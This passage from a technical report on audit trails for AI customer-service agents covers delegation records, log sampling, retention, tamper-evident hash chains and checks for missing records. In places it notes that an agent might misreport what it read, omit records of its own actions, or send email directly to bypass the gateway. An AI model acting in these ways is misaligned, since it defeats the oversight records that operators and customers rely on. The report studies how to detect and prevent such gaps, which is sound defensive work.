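| Rollback | The service restores an earlier state | Identifiers for the restored files, transcript and memory, and any effects already committed |
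| Delegation | Another agent receives a task | The task, information and permissions passed on, and the result returned |

The record of the memory write would label Keith Lowry's claim as his unverified statement. The label has to stay attached through later merging and summarizing, or the claim will again look like a fact from the database. If a summary combines trusted and untrusted text, the whole summary should get the lower-trust label. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing the two separately to avoid this.

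Compaction can also lose an instruction. If Marian Hobbs says early in a long chat that nothing should go to her old email address, and the summary omits this, the agent may later write to that address. A list of which instructions the summary kept and dropped would show an investigator where the mistake began.

All eight records can share one format that lists the transfer type, step, session, time, responsible person, inputs, outputs, and any checks and their results. The output of one transfer is often an input to the next, so matching identifiers let an investigator trace a lookup back through memory to the original message. The records can hold fingerprints and pointers, while the full text stays in a separate protected store. The service must keep the original message for as long as it keeps any memory derived from it, or the pointer will refer to a message that no longer exists.

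The code around the model should write these records, since the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Existing services can start by recording actions and approvals. Shah and Kathrotia would then add the sources of inputs, then summaries and memories, and finally rollbacks.

### What the provider and the deployer each hold

The supplier runs its agents, but another company runs the model. Nian and colleagues point out that when a system spans several vendors, each may hold only part of the trace. If both companies kept everything available to them, the records for the first draft of Marian Hobbs's email would divide roughly as follows.

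| Question | Supplier (deployer) | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Marian Hobbs, signed in | The supplier's account, and a customer identifier only if the supplier sends one |
| What did the model receive? | The prompt it sent, and the search that fetched both payment histories | The prompt that arrived |
| What ran? | The model name requested and the name returned | The exact model and serving software |
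| Did a provider's filter intervene? | The signal in the response | The filter's own results |
| What happened to the proposed email? | The block, the later approval and the handover | The proposal, and whatever the supplier included in later prompts |

Neither company can see what the mail company did with an email after accepting it. The supplier would need the mail company's records to show that a copy reached the landlord's mail server.

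Some questions can be answered only with both the supplier's and the provider's records. For example, if the supplier's software undoes a faulty step and removes it from the conversation, the provider's server may still hold a cache of work on that text, which could influence the next answer. The supplier's records show that it removed the text, but only the provider can see whether the cache remained. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend recording the identifiers of the restored state and of the server's cache and session. If the provider doesn't reveal the server's identifiers, the record should state that the cache was not visible.

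To join their records, the companies need identifiers that both have stored. The most useful is the response identifier, which the provider generates and returns with each answer. It won't help if the connection fails before the answer arrives, so the supplier should also generate its own request identifier and send it with the call, if the provider accepts one. Fingerprints of the prompt and response can confirm a match. For the final step, the mail company's message identifier can be used to join the records. Without shared identifiers, investigators have to match times, accounts and contents, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had to do after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

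Shared request identifiers don't show on whose authority an agent is acting. OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account, partly solves this. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how software can obtain tokens for impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the mail company would see only the person the agent acted for. With delegation, it could also see the agent, which is better for an audit trail.

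Longer chains of delegation are harder to trace. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but that no standard makes the logs of three organisations consistent or lets a reader cross-reference them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026 draft) likewise says there is no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across several kinds of token.

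According to *AIP* (2026), the protocols MCP and A2A define how agents communicate but not who they are, and neither records delegation for audit. *AIP* proposes a chain of tokens that carries identity and limited permissions from agent to agent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an auditing architecture at the IETF, an internet standards body, that records delegations. Until such work becomes an established standard, the supplier can require the mail company by contract to store DEL-32 or DEL-7 with each message.

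### Recovering authorship when the records are gone

Suppose somebody has copied Marian Hobbs's email into a report and the supplier has lost its logs. The report doesn't show which agent wrote which sentence. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to work this out from the text.

Each agent has a secret key. As its model chooses each token, the software slightly changes the probabilities in a pattern that depends on the key. A reader won't notice the pattern, but an auditor with a list of all the keys can measure which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of about 64 tokens. A sharp change in the best fit suggests that another agent took over.

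The main tests used conversations among four to six agents, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the correct agent, depending on the arrangement and number of agents. General-purpose language models given only the text assigned fewer than 33% correctly. At 85% accuracy, the auditor would assign about 60 of the 410 tokens in Marian Hobbs's second draft to the wrong agent.

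A second experiment produced much lower figures, 21.5% to 24.5%, but it measured how often a language model could identify which agent had caused a task to fail. The researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, restored them using the hidden patterns, and asked the model in three different ways which agent was responsible. With the original names intact, the model was right 33% to 54% of the time, so the diagnosis was difficult even with complete information. Without names or hidden patterns, it was right at most 4.2% of the time.

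The method therefore recovers useful information only if somebody set it up before the text was written. Every agent must use its key, and the auditor must have the list. A deployer that uses a provider's model through an ordinary interface may be unable to change the token probabilities. Rewriting also weakens the pattern. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than five percentage points. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the pattern.

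Even perfect recovery would show only who wrote the words. Joan Pell's approval, the blocked first draft and the copy to the landlord leave no pattern in the email's text. Nian and colleagues accept that such recovery cannot check a policy or repair an altered record, and do not consider it a substitute for good logging.

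## Choosing what to store, redact, sample and delete

Keeping every span, prompt and email forever would help investigators, but it would be expensive and increase the risk to customers' privacy. The supplier has to decide which records to keep in full, which to keep only in part, and when to delete each one.

### How much data there is

A service far larger than the supplier's might handle 10 million requests a day, with each request producing eight 1 KB spans and 20 KB of content (prompts, replies and tool results). These figures are invented, and the totals are calculated from them.

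| | Per request | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (the spans without any text) | 8 KB | 80 GB | 14.4 TB |
| Content | 20 KB | 200 GB | 36 TB |
| Total | 28 KB | 280 GB | 50.4 TB |

The sizes are plausible. Audit records averaged 524 bytes in a test by Shah and Kathrotia, so 1 KB leaves some room. A token is about four characters, so the three model calls for Marian Hobbs's email involved about 46 KB of text. Most of that is repetition, because each prompt contains the one before it. A service that stored each passage once would need about 16 KB. Logs of agents that work from screenshots take up far more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the screenshots from a thousand recorded steps take up hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with half a megabyte for the audit records.

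At the supplier's own 10,000 requests a day, the total after 180 days is 50 GB, so the supplier can easily keep every trace. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests considering sampling at 1,000 traces a second, and perhaps avoiding it at a few tens a second or fewer. Ten million requests a day is about 116 a second, which falls between those two rates.

### Sampling before and after the request

In head sampling, the service decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace, usually by a calculation on the trace identifier. Every component gets the same result, so the kept traces are complete. The method adds little overhead, but it can't favour the requests that turn out to matter. At 10:02:11, for example, nobody knows that a check is about to block Marian Hobbs's first draft.

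Tail sampling waits until most or all of a trace's spans have arrived, then applies rules such as "keep every trace that contains an error". OpenTelemetry's guide to the method explains that services must first produce every span, so tail sampling saves storage but not the work of producing them. The sampler also has to hold unfinished traces. Marian Hobbs's request took seven and a half minutes, so a sampler that waited only one minute would decide before Joan Pell had approved anything.

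Holding so much data can take dozens or even hundreds of machines, according to OpenTelemetry, and a sampler that can't keep up may have to switch to a cruder method. An attacker who flooded the service with requests could therefore make the sampler discard the traces of the attack.

Random sampling works well for estimating averages. At a 1% sampling rate, the large service would keep about 100,000 traces a day. If 3% of its requests ended in refusal, the estimate from the sample would nearly always fall between 2.9% and 3.1%.

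Keeping a random 1% of traces works badly for rare events. If a fault sends three customers somebody else's account history, the chance of keeping at least one of the three traces is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The chance of keeping all three is one in a million. A fault would have to affect 299 requests before the service had a 95% chance of keeping at least one of their traces.

### Records that the service should never sample

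Discarding a trace removes all its fields, so the service can no longer check that request against any rule that needs one of them. The service should therefore exempt from sampling any record needed to apply a policy or investigate a foreseeable complaint.

That protects every decision record, including those that allowed the three misdirected emails, and every refusal. A tail sampler that kept only errors would discard Keith Lowry's request, because a correct refusal isn't an error, but a customer may dispute a refusal months later. Side effects (changes outside the service, such as emails and refunds) need the same protection because nobody can undo them. Only a complete list of sent emails can show that a particular email never went out.

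To estimate how much storage this requires, suppose the eight spans are a root span, three checks, one tool call, one search and two model calls. The service keeps the root span, the checks and the tool call for every request. It keeps the whole trace for the 3% of requests that end in refusal, and samples the remaining spans at 1%.

| Method | Metadata per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80 GB | 14.4 TB |
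| Keep 1% of traces at random | 0.8 GB | 0.14 TB |
| Never sample protected records; sample the rest at 1% | 51 GB | 9.2 TB |

The third method takes 64 times as much space as random sampling and saves only about a third of the space needed to keep everything. The energy supplier would save even less. Its rule that the service may retrieve only the signed-in customer's account depends on the search results, so it would have to keep the search spans too. It would also need to copy the name of the model that replied and the provider's response identifier from each model call onto the root span, or it could not match an unsampled call with the provider's records.

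A service that follows the rule has little metadata left to cut. Larger savings have to come from the 200 GB of content.

### Four ways to handle prompts and emails

The service can store the full text, a redacted version, a fingerprint, or a pointer to text in a separately locked store.

| Stored form | What becomes undecidable | Remaining privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full text in the telemetry | Nothing that depends on the text | Everyone who can read the telemetry, including a thief, can read the customers' data |
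| Redacted text | Any question about a masked value, such as whose account number appeared in the first draft | Redaction software misses some details, and the remaining text may still identify somebody |
| Fingerprint only | What the text said, unless somebody can supply a copy to compare | An attacker can recover short or predictable text by guessing |
| Pointer to a locked store, with a fingerprint | Nothing until the service deletes the text, then the same as for a fingerprint alone | A second copy of the data exists, though fewer people can open it |

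OpenTelemetry's libraries omit content by default. The project considers it suitable to record full text on spans when the volume is manageable and the store complies with any privacy rules, for example before a service goes live. For production, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store when volume or sensitive data is a concern.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends redacting personal data before it reaches any log, because every later access to the log would otherwise raise a data protection concern. This is sensible for the logs that engineers read every day, but it has a serious drawback for an audit trail, since nobody can restore the removed data. If the account numbers were masked, for example, nobody could accurately replay the block on Marian Hobbs's first draft. Replacing each number with a consistent label,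 such as "account A" and "account B", would at least show that the draft contained two accounts.

An attacker can't work out a text from its fingerprint alone, but can compute the fingerprint of every likely text and look for a match. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in 100 seconds. Whole emails can be vulnerable too. The supplier's account histories follow a template, so an attacker who already knew Marian Hobbs's details might lack only the size of her monthly payment. If she pays the same amount every month, between £20 and £300, there are about 28,000 possible emails to try.

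Shah and Kathrotia recommend fingerprinting identifiers with keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. This prevents outsiders from testing guesses, but not employees who have the key. Another method is to generate a long random value for each email, include it in the fingerprint, and keep it with the text in the locked store. The check, the approval and the mail service must all use the same value, or their fingerprints of one email won't match. When the service deletes the text, it also deletes the random value, so nobody can recover the text by guessing.

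Records without text can be useful. Shah and Kathrotia tested their scheme on 240 simulated runs of an agent, half of which contained planted faults. Simple comparisons of identifiers, fingerprints and labels caught 91.7% of the faults. The faults they missed were summaries in which rewording had dropped one of the user's instructions, which only someone reading the text would notice. Adding a language model to read the text raised the figure to 98.3%. Since the same people planted the faults and designed the checks, the results probably overstate how well the scheme works, but they suggest that text is useful mainly for checking meaning.

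For the supplier, the locked store is the best choice. The decision record should hold the pointer to the stored text as well as the span. OpenTelemetry's design has software save the text whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so if only the span holds the pointer, the sampler may discard it and leave a text that nobody can find. OpenTelemetry has not yet settled on a common way to write these pointers, so the supplier must define its own field and use it everywhere.

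### Evidence and privacy law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a company keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation), and only for as long as it needs it. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The UK has very similar rules.

Suppose Malcolm Hobbs follows up his complaint by asking the supplier to erase his data. The blocked draft contains his payments, and it is also the best evidence of what the agent tried to send. Article 17 has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so the supplier could probably keep the draft while the dispute lasts. It would find it much harder to justify storing every customer's emails for years in case someone complains.

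AWS recommends keeping compliance records in storage that nobody can alter, but this may prevent the supplier from honouring a valid erasure request. The supplier can put the decision record and fingerprint there and leave the text in the locked store, where deletion is possible. It could also encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy the key when the text must be erased. The decision record needs an expiry date too, because it still shows that Marian Hobbs asked for her account history, and that fact is itself personal data.

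A court can also order a supplier to keep or hand over any text it stores, including text it has promised to delete. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

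### What the model providers keep

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts or replies after answering. Without one, the main providers' positions in November 2026 were as follows.

| Service | Default | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days | Requires OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's *API and data retention*, for most Claude models | No prompts or replies, apart from features that need storage | By agreement |
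| The same, for "Covered Models" | Prompts and replies for 30 days | Only with Anthropic's express permission |

Covered Models are those that Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2. For other models, an earlier Anthropic article, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, gives a different default of deletion within 30 days. A deployer should assume the longer period unless its contract specifies a shorter one.

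Google's logging terms depend on the product. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* says that Google may log prompts if a classifier detects suspicious activity, and stores them for up to 30 days. Developers using the Gemini API can also keep logs for their own use. Google's *Data logging and sharing* sets a default limit of 55 days on these logs, but those that developers save to a dataset have no set limit.

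Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, and some features store data regardless of the agreement. For example, anything saved through its conversations interface remains until the customer deletes it. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years even under zero retention. Its standard terms also allow it to keep safety classifier scores for up to seven years, so a score can remain on file for five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

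Both companies argue that detecting misuse requires some record of past requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each looks minor alone, and the pattern appears only when software compares them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) likewise says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. The argument is sound, and it also applies to the supplier, which could not connect Keith Lowry's two attempts to reach Edith Crane's data if it deleted each request after replying. But neither company's announcement gives figures on how much misuse the stored data has revealed, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

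Anthropic and OpenAI initially differed on who should hold the data. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* contrasted Anthropic's 30-day retention rule with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. In OpenAI's system, the text stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's under a key the customer controls. Software scans the text for patterns and sends OpenAI only the type of activity it has detected. Anthropic has since announced a similar arrangement. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storage in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys and at the customer's expense. Until that is ready, Anthropic offers some customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models.

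These arrangements improve privacy but give the deployer more work. Anthropic's arrangement sends alerts to the customer, who must find staff to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

A deployer that reaches a model through a cloud company should check both the cloud company's terms and the model developer's. Anthropic says retained data from Covered Models on Google Cloud stays in Google Cloud's environment. But Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing of that data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

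The provider's copy is at best a short-term backup for the supplier's audit trail. The provider usually deletes it within 30 days, and under zero retention it doesn't keep one. Zero retention covers only the provider's systems, so it doesn't reduce the supplier's responsibility for the prompts in its own logs.

### How long to keep each record

AWS, which sells log storage, recommends a different retention period for each purpose.

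| Type of log | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | Development | 7 to 14 days |
| Operations | Investigating incidents and recent trends | 30 to 90 days |
| Compliance | Audits and legal proceedings | 1 to 7 years, depending on regulation |

Separating the tiers is good advice, because a single retention period would be too short for the audit trail or too expensive for the rest. AWS doesn't explain how it chose the numbers, so a company should compare them with its own experience.

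Cost often decides which logs companies keep. Dynatrace's *The State of Log Management 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 450 senior technology leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $750 million. They estimated that AI workloads had increased their log volume by 93% in a year, and that they spent nearly $2.5 million annually on logging. One headline finding is that organizations exclude an average of 86% of their log data, but in the text below it, that figure covers only the nearly half of organizations that discard or don't collect logs. If the others excluded nothing, the average across all of them would be about 43%. The figures are managers' estimates, and Dynatrace sells a product that it presents as the solution. The survey is fair evidence that large companies commonly discard logs to save money, but weak evidence of how much.

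Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* points out that the teams that trim logs usually have spending targets, while the investigators who will need those logs work elsewhere. A team that sees only the storage bill has no reason to keep a record for another three months.

The remedy is to base the retention period on how long incidents take to come to light. A record has to last until someone discovers the incident and an investigator can identify the record and stop its deletion. In one incident involving a Medicare portal, 55 days passed between the access and its discovery. A 30-day log would have lost the evidence 25 days before the discovery, while a 90-day log would have left investigators 35 days to find and preserve it.

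Suppose the supplier reviews 20 past incidents and finds that it discovered 18 of them within 60 days, but the slowest took 150. If investigators need up to 30 days to find and preserve the records, keeping logs for 90 days would have been enough for 18 of the incidents, and 180 days for all 20. Even 180 days may be too short, because the review omits incidents that nobody discovered, some of which may have been missed because the logs were already gone. Legal minimums, such as those in the EU AI Act, may also require a longer period.

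The supplier can then compare the delay with the cost. For the large service with 10 million requests a day, each additional 30 days of retention adds 6 TB of content but only about 1.5 TB of metadata. The supplier could therefore keep the decision records for years and be more selective with the text. For example, it could keep all text for 30 days, then keep text until day 180 only for refusals and for requests that sent something outside the company. If those make up a tenth of requests, the service stores 6 TB + 3 TB = 9 TB of text at any time, instead of the 36 TB needed to keep all text for 180 days.

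This plan can leave the supplier unable to answer a complaint. Suppose a customer complains on day 55 that the agent revealed his payments to somebody else in a chat reply. The text has already been deleted, because nothing left the company by email and nobody refused anything. The decision record would show only that the output check allowed the reply. If the check had also recorded which account numbers it found, the supplier could still answer the complaint. By recording such facts before the text is deleted, the supplier can answer later questions about it, provided that the designer anticipated those questions and the check extracted the facts correctly.

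Once somebody reports an incident, the supplier needs to suspend deletion of any records that may be relevant. This suspension, called a legal hold when it serves a legal dispute, must cover every store, including debug logs that would otherwise be deleted within a week. The supplier should also contact the model provider immediately, since the provider may delete its copy within days. The deletion software should check the list of holds each time it runs, and record what it deleted and under which retention rule. An investigator who finds no records for a given day can then tell whether they expired on schedule or went missing.

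## Detecting missing and altered records

Suppose Malcolm Hobbs takes his complaint to a lawyer, and the supplier produces its decision records to show that it never sent his payments to anyone. The lawyer could object that somebody changed the records after the complaint arrived, or that they are incomplete, because an email to the wrong person might have left no record.

Cryptography helps most with detecting altered records. If a fingerprint of a record is stored where a forger can't reach it, any later change to the record will show. Cryptography helps only partly with missing records. The surviving records can reveal that one was removed, but a record the service never wrote has no fingerprint. To find those gaps, the supplier has to compare its trail with something else, such as an independent count of requests.

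Few systems protect their records even against alteration. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had cryptographic protection or any other way to reveal tampering.

### A hash chain over three records

In a hash chain, each record contains a fingerprint of the record before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for AI agents that computes the fingerprint as follows:

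`prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))`

JCS arranges the previous record's fields in a fixed order and layout, so the same record always produces the same bytes. SHA-256 hashes those bytes into a 32-byte value, which `hex` writes as 64 characters. This fingerprint covers the whole previous record, including that record's `prev_hash`, so it depends on every earlier record in the chain.

Three records from Marian Hobbs's request might form this chain. The shortened fingerprints are invented.

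| Record | Contents | Stored `prev_hash` | Fingerprint of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A check blocked email-1 at 10:02:21 | None | 3f8a… |
| 2 | Joan Pell approved email-2 at 10:09:38 | 3f8a… | c27d… |
| 3 | The mail service accepted email-2 at 10:09:41 | c27d… | 91be… |

Suppose an employee replaces Joan Pell's name in record 2 with Ruth Askew's. The fingerprint of record 2 changes to e640…, but record 3 still contains the old one, c27d…, so the two no longer match. A more careful forger would also update the fingerprint in record 3.

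| Check | No edit | Name changed in record 2 | Name changed, and record 3 updated to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 2 contains the fingerprint of record 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Record 3 contains the fingerprint of record 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Record 3 matches a copy of its fingerprint held elsewhere | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Updating record 3 changes its fingerprint, so the link in a record 4, if there were one, would fail next. The forger therefore has to recompute every link up to the newest record. On Sharif's figures, arranging and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so a forger could rewrite a chain of a million records in under two minutes. A copy of the latest fingerprint held elsewhere would expose the forgery, because it would not match the rewritten chain.

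A broken link doesn't prove tampering, because a crash during writing or a storage fault can also break the chain. Sharif acknowledges this, but his verification procedure labels every broken chain as tampered. Investigators should keep the broken chain as they found it, along with any data they recover, and look for the cause.

Hash chains also complicate lawful deletion. If the supplier has to erase record 2, the link from record 3 fails just as it would after a forgery. Sharif's solution is to replace the erased record with a tombstone, which keeps the record's identifier, time and original fingerprint and gives a reason for the deletion. The verifier compares record 3 with the stored fingerprint and accepts the break. However, an employee who wanted to hide who approved the email could also replace the approval with a tombstone. The supplier should therefore restrict the power to create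 tombstones as tightly as the power to delete. It will need few tombstones if it keeps the text of emails in the locked store, outside the chain.

### Proving that one record belongs to a large log

To check record 2 against the latest fingerprint of a chain, the lawyer would need every later record. In a log of a million records, that could be hundreds of megabytes of data, much of it about other customers.

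A Merkle tree avoids this. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with a log of four records. The software hashes each record, then hashes the fingerprints of records 1 and 2 together, and those of records 3 and 4 together. It then hashes the two results together to get a single fingerprint for the whole log, called the tree head. A change to any record changes the tree head.

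To prove that record 2 is in this log, the supplier gives the lawyer record 2, the fingerprint of record 1, and the combined fingerprint of records 3 and 4. She hashes record 2, combines the result with each fingerprint in turn, and compares the final value with a tree head she already trusts, all without seeing the other records.

Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of four records needs two and a log of eight needs three. A log of a million records needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes.

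In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted Merkle trees, which were already well known, to logs that keep growing. They found that proving a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, but took 3 KB with their prototype.

Their design, the history tree, can also prove that a newer version of a log contains an older version unchanged. Suppose an auditor has the supplier's tree heads from Monday and Tuesday. The supplier sends a small part of the tree, with just enough fingerprints to compute both tree heads. If the results match the tree heads the auditor has, all of Monday's records are still in Tuesday's log, in the same positions and with the same contents. A supplier that had rewritten the log from Monday morning onward couldn't produce such a proof.

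The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures. At 10 million requests a day and eight spans per request, the large service in the storage example would produce an average of about 930 records a second. Even the 2009 prototype could have kept up with that average rate.

Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old events and prove that the log's owner deleted only those it was allowed to. The tree stores attributes of the events beneath each branch. If these attributes included expiry dates, for example, the supplier could remove a branch and show that everything in it had expired.

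The best-known use of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, an IETF standard for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Domain owners can watch the logs for fraudulently obtained certificates. Outsiders can check the logs with Merkle proofs, without having to trust the companies that run them. The supplier can't make its customers' records public, but it can publish the tree head.

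### Signatures and outside copies

A signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the supplier's recording software signs each record, the lawyer can confirm that a record came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it since. Hash chains and signatures are the top two levels of the integrity scale that Nian and colleagues use. Sharif estimates that signing brings the total overhead to about two milliseconds a record, consistent with the small delay that the Aegis firewall added.

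A signature doesn't protect against the person who holds the private key. If the supplier's administrator has it, they can change record 2, recompute the chain and sign every record again. The result would pass every check that uses only the supplier's data. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) makes a similar objection to logs that only the operator controls, because the operator can change them and no third party has vouched for them.

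The supplier can answer this objection by regularly sending the latest fingerprint, with the number of records it covers, to someone outside the company, such as an auditor or a timestamping service that signs the fingerprint and the time. The fingerprint reveals nothing readable about customers. If the supplier sends one every hour, a forger could still rewrite Joan Pell's approval undetected between 10:09 and 11:00, but a log rewritten after that would not match the 11:00 fingerprint. Sending fingerprints more often shortens this period but takes more time in total. Sharif puts the time for a timestamp request at 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends covering many records with each request.

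Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. A dishonest operator could also show one version of the log to an auditor and another to a court. To catch this, the recipients must compare the fingerprints they received, or the operator must publish each fingerprint where everyone sees the same value.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
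| Hash chain or Merkle tree | A change by someone who doesn't recompute the later fingerprints | A complete rewrite, or deletion of the newest records |
| Signature on each record | A change by anyone without the private key | A rewrite by an operator who holds all the keys, or deletion of the newest records |
| Latest fingerprint and record count held outside | Any change to the records it covers, even by an operator with all the keys | Changes to records written since then |

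Deletion of the newest records is easy to miss. If someone removes record 3 from the chain above, records 1 and 2 still match, and the email appears never to have been sent. Only the outside record count, or a later record that refers to record 3, would show that it had existed.

None of these methods can detect a record that was false when the service wrote it. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious source could insert garbage into their log. Some agent transcripts that came to light in 2026 were partly false, and a hash chain would have preserved the false passages along with the rest.

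### Who should write the record

The risk of false entries depends largely on who writes them. If the support agent logs its own actions, a faulty or manipulated agent can omit the email it should not have sent. Sharif allows agents to keep their own logs only at the two lowest of his five trust levels, and recommends a separate recorder for the others. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another proposed format, the platform that runs the log signs every entry, so an agent can't forge its own trail.

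The best place for the recorder is the component that checks each action and decides whether to carry it out, which for the supplier is the gateway. Nian and colleagues argue that only controls that operate while the agent runs can both observe an action and create protected evidence of it as it happens.

The gateway's records will be complete only if the agent has no other way to act. The supplier should therefore give the mail company's password to the gateway and not to the agent. If the agent had the password too, it could send an email directly and leave no record. The gateway also needs its own credential for adding records and its own signing key, neither of which the agent or the engineers can use.

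| Party | Add records | Read records | Delete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | No | No | No |
| Gateway | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers who run the service | No | A searchable copy | No |
| Custodian outside the engineering team | No | Yes | After the retention period, with a second person's consent |

Ojewale and colleagues propose an architecture that suits this division. Small programs emit the events, a separate append-only store holds them, and auditors have their own interface. Sharif recommends two stores, one that engineers can search and one that is append-only. A compliance team or outside auditor runs the append-only store, and someone compares the two every hour or every day. A difference means one store has lost or changed a record.

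Write-once storage, which prevents records from being changed or deleted before a set date, is a good choice for the protected store. But its security depends on the storage working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach noted of the commercial products of their time. A chain with outside fingerprints lets the supplier check that the storage worked correctly.

Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of a gateway recording an agent, but the supplier owns the gateway and could be embarrassed by its records. Separating the recorder from the agent guards against a misbehaving agent, but guarding against the supplier requires a custodian or an outside fingerprint that the supplier's managers can't control.

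### Logs that companies only think they have

All of this protects only records that exist. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak discusses incidents in which employees used AI tools without their employer's approval. She says her team has many times asked an organisation for logs and heard three days later that it couldn't find them or didn't store them after all. Some organisations had never logged certain events, although they believed they had. Firewall logs of connections to AI services, often the clearest evidence of what data left the organisation, are typically the first to disappear.

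Wityak is a vice-president at LevelBlue, a security company that responds to such incidents, so she has a commercial reason to stress the problem. She gives no figures, and organisations that need outside responders may keep worse logs than others. Her account is still useful because responders see what happens when somebody asks for the logs, whereas a survey of managers would mostly record their beliefs. The supplier can check its own logs before an incident by asking staff to produce the complete trail of one randomly chosen request from last month.

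### Four checks for missing records

**Entry and exit markers.** Every stage can have the same opening and closing markers as an approval. An entry without an exit means the stage is still running, it crashed, or its last record was lost. If both markers are missing, the stage may not have run. Nian and colleagues consider it an open measurement problem to distinguish a stage that didn't run from one that wasn't recorded. The supplier can narrow the problem by listing the stages every request must pass through. For example, every chat reply must have an output check, so a reply with no markers for that check is a fault whether the check didn't run or wasn't recorded.

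A gap in the gateway's sequence numbers reveals a lost record, but only once a later record arrives. The gateway can therefore report its latest number every minute, even when it has nothing else to send. It should also attach a new identifier to the series each time it restarts, because numbers that begin again at 1 could otherwise look like duplicates.

**Synthetic test requests.** The supplier can create an invented customer and have it ask for somebody else's account once an hour. The trail should contain a blocked lookup with the reason code `NOT_ACCOUNT_HOLDER`. If it doesn't, some part of the recording is broken. This test finds a complete failure within an hour but often misses small losses. If the service loses one trail in a hundred at random, 24 tests a day have only a 21% chance of detecting a loss that day. The supplier should keep the list of test requests away from the service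 so that it can't treat them differently from real ones.

**The balance of requests.** Every request that enters the service should have exactly one outcome or still be waiting for one. At 10,000 requests a day, the supplier receives a million in 100 days. Its totals might then look like this.

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Received | 1,000,000 |
| Delivered | 962,400 |
| Refused | 31,000 |
| Failed | 6,100 |
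| Pending | 400 |
| Unexplained | 100 |

The four outcomes add up to 999,900, so 100 of the 1,000,000 requests that entered the service have no recorded result. They are only 0.01% of the total, and no dashboard of error rates would show them, but they could include three account histories sent to the wrong people.

The supplier should list the 100 requests and find the last stage each one reached. If they occur about once a day and most stop at the model call, occasional crashes are a likely cause. If all 100 come from one afternoon, or all involve the same supervisor, somebody should find out why. If a request stopped just before an email was due to go out, the mail company's records can show whether the email was sent.

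The 400 pending requests need checking too, because a request whose final record was lost will still appear as pending. A draft can normally wait ten minutes for Joan Pell, but one that has waited ten weeks should already have expired, and the service should have counted it as a refusal.

### Why the totals are not enough

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, sets out the balance as a formal rule. The service writes an "attempt" record for each request, before any safety check begins. Later it writes one outcome, which refers to that attempt:

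attempts = denials + generated outputs + errors

The outcomes must also match the attempts one by one, because errors can cancel out in the totals. If 100 requests had no outcome and the service counted 100 others twice, the totals would still agree. A missing outcome means that the log is incomplete or the request is still in progress. An outcome without an attempt suggests that somebody invented the outcome or that the service failed to log the request. Two outcomes for one attempt mean that the data is corrupt.

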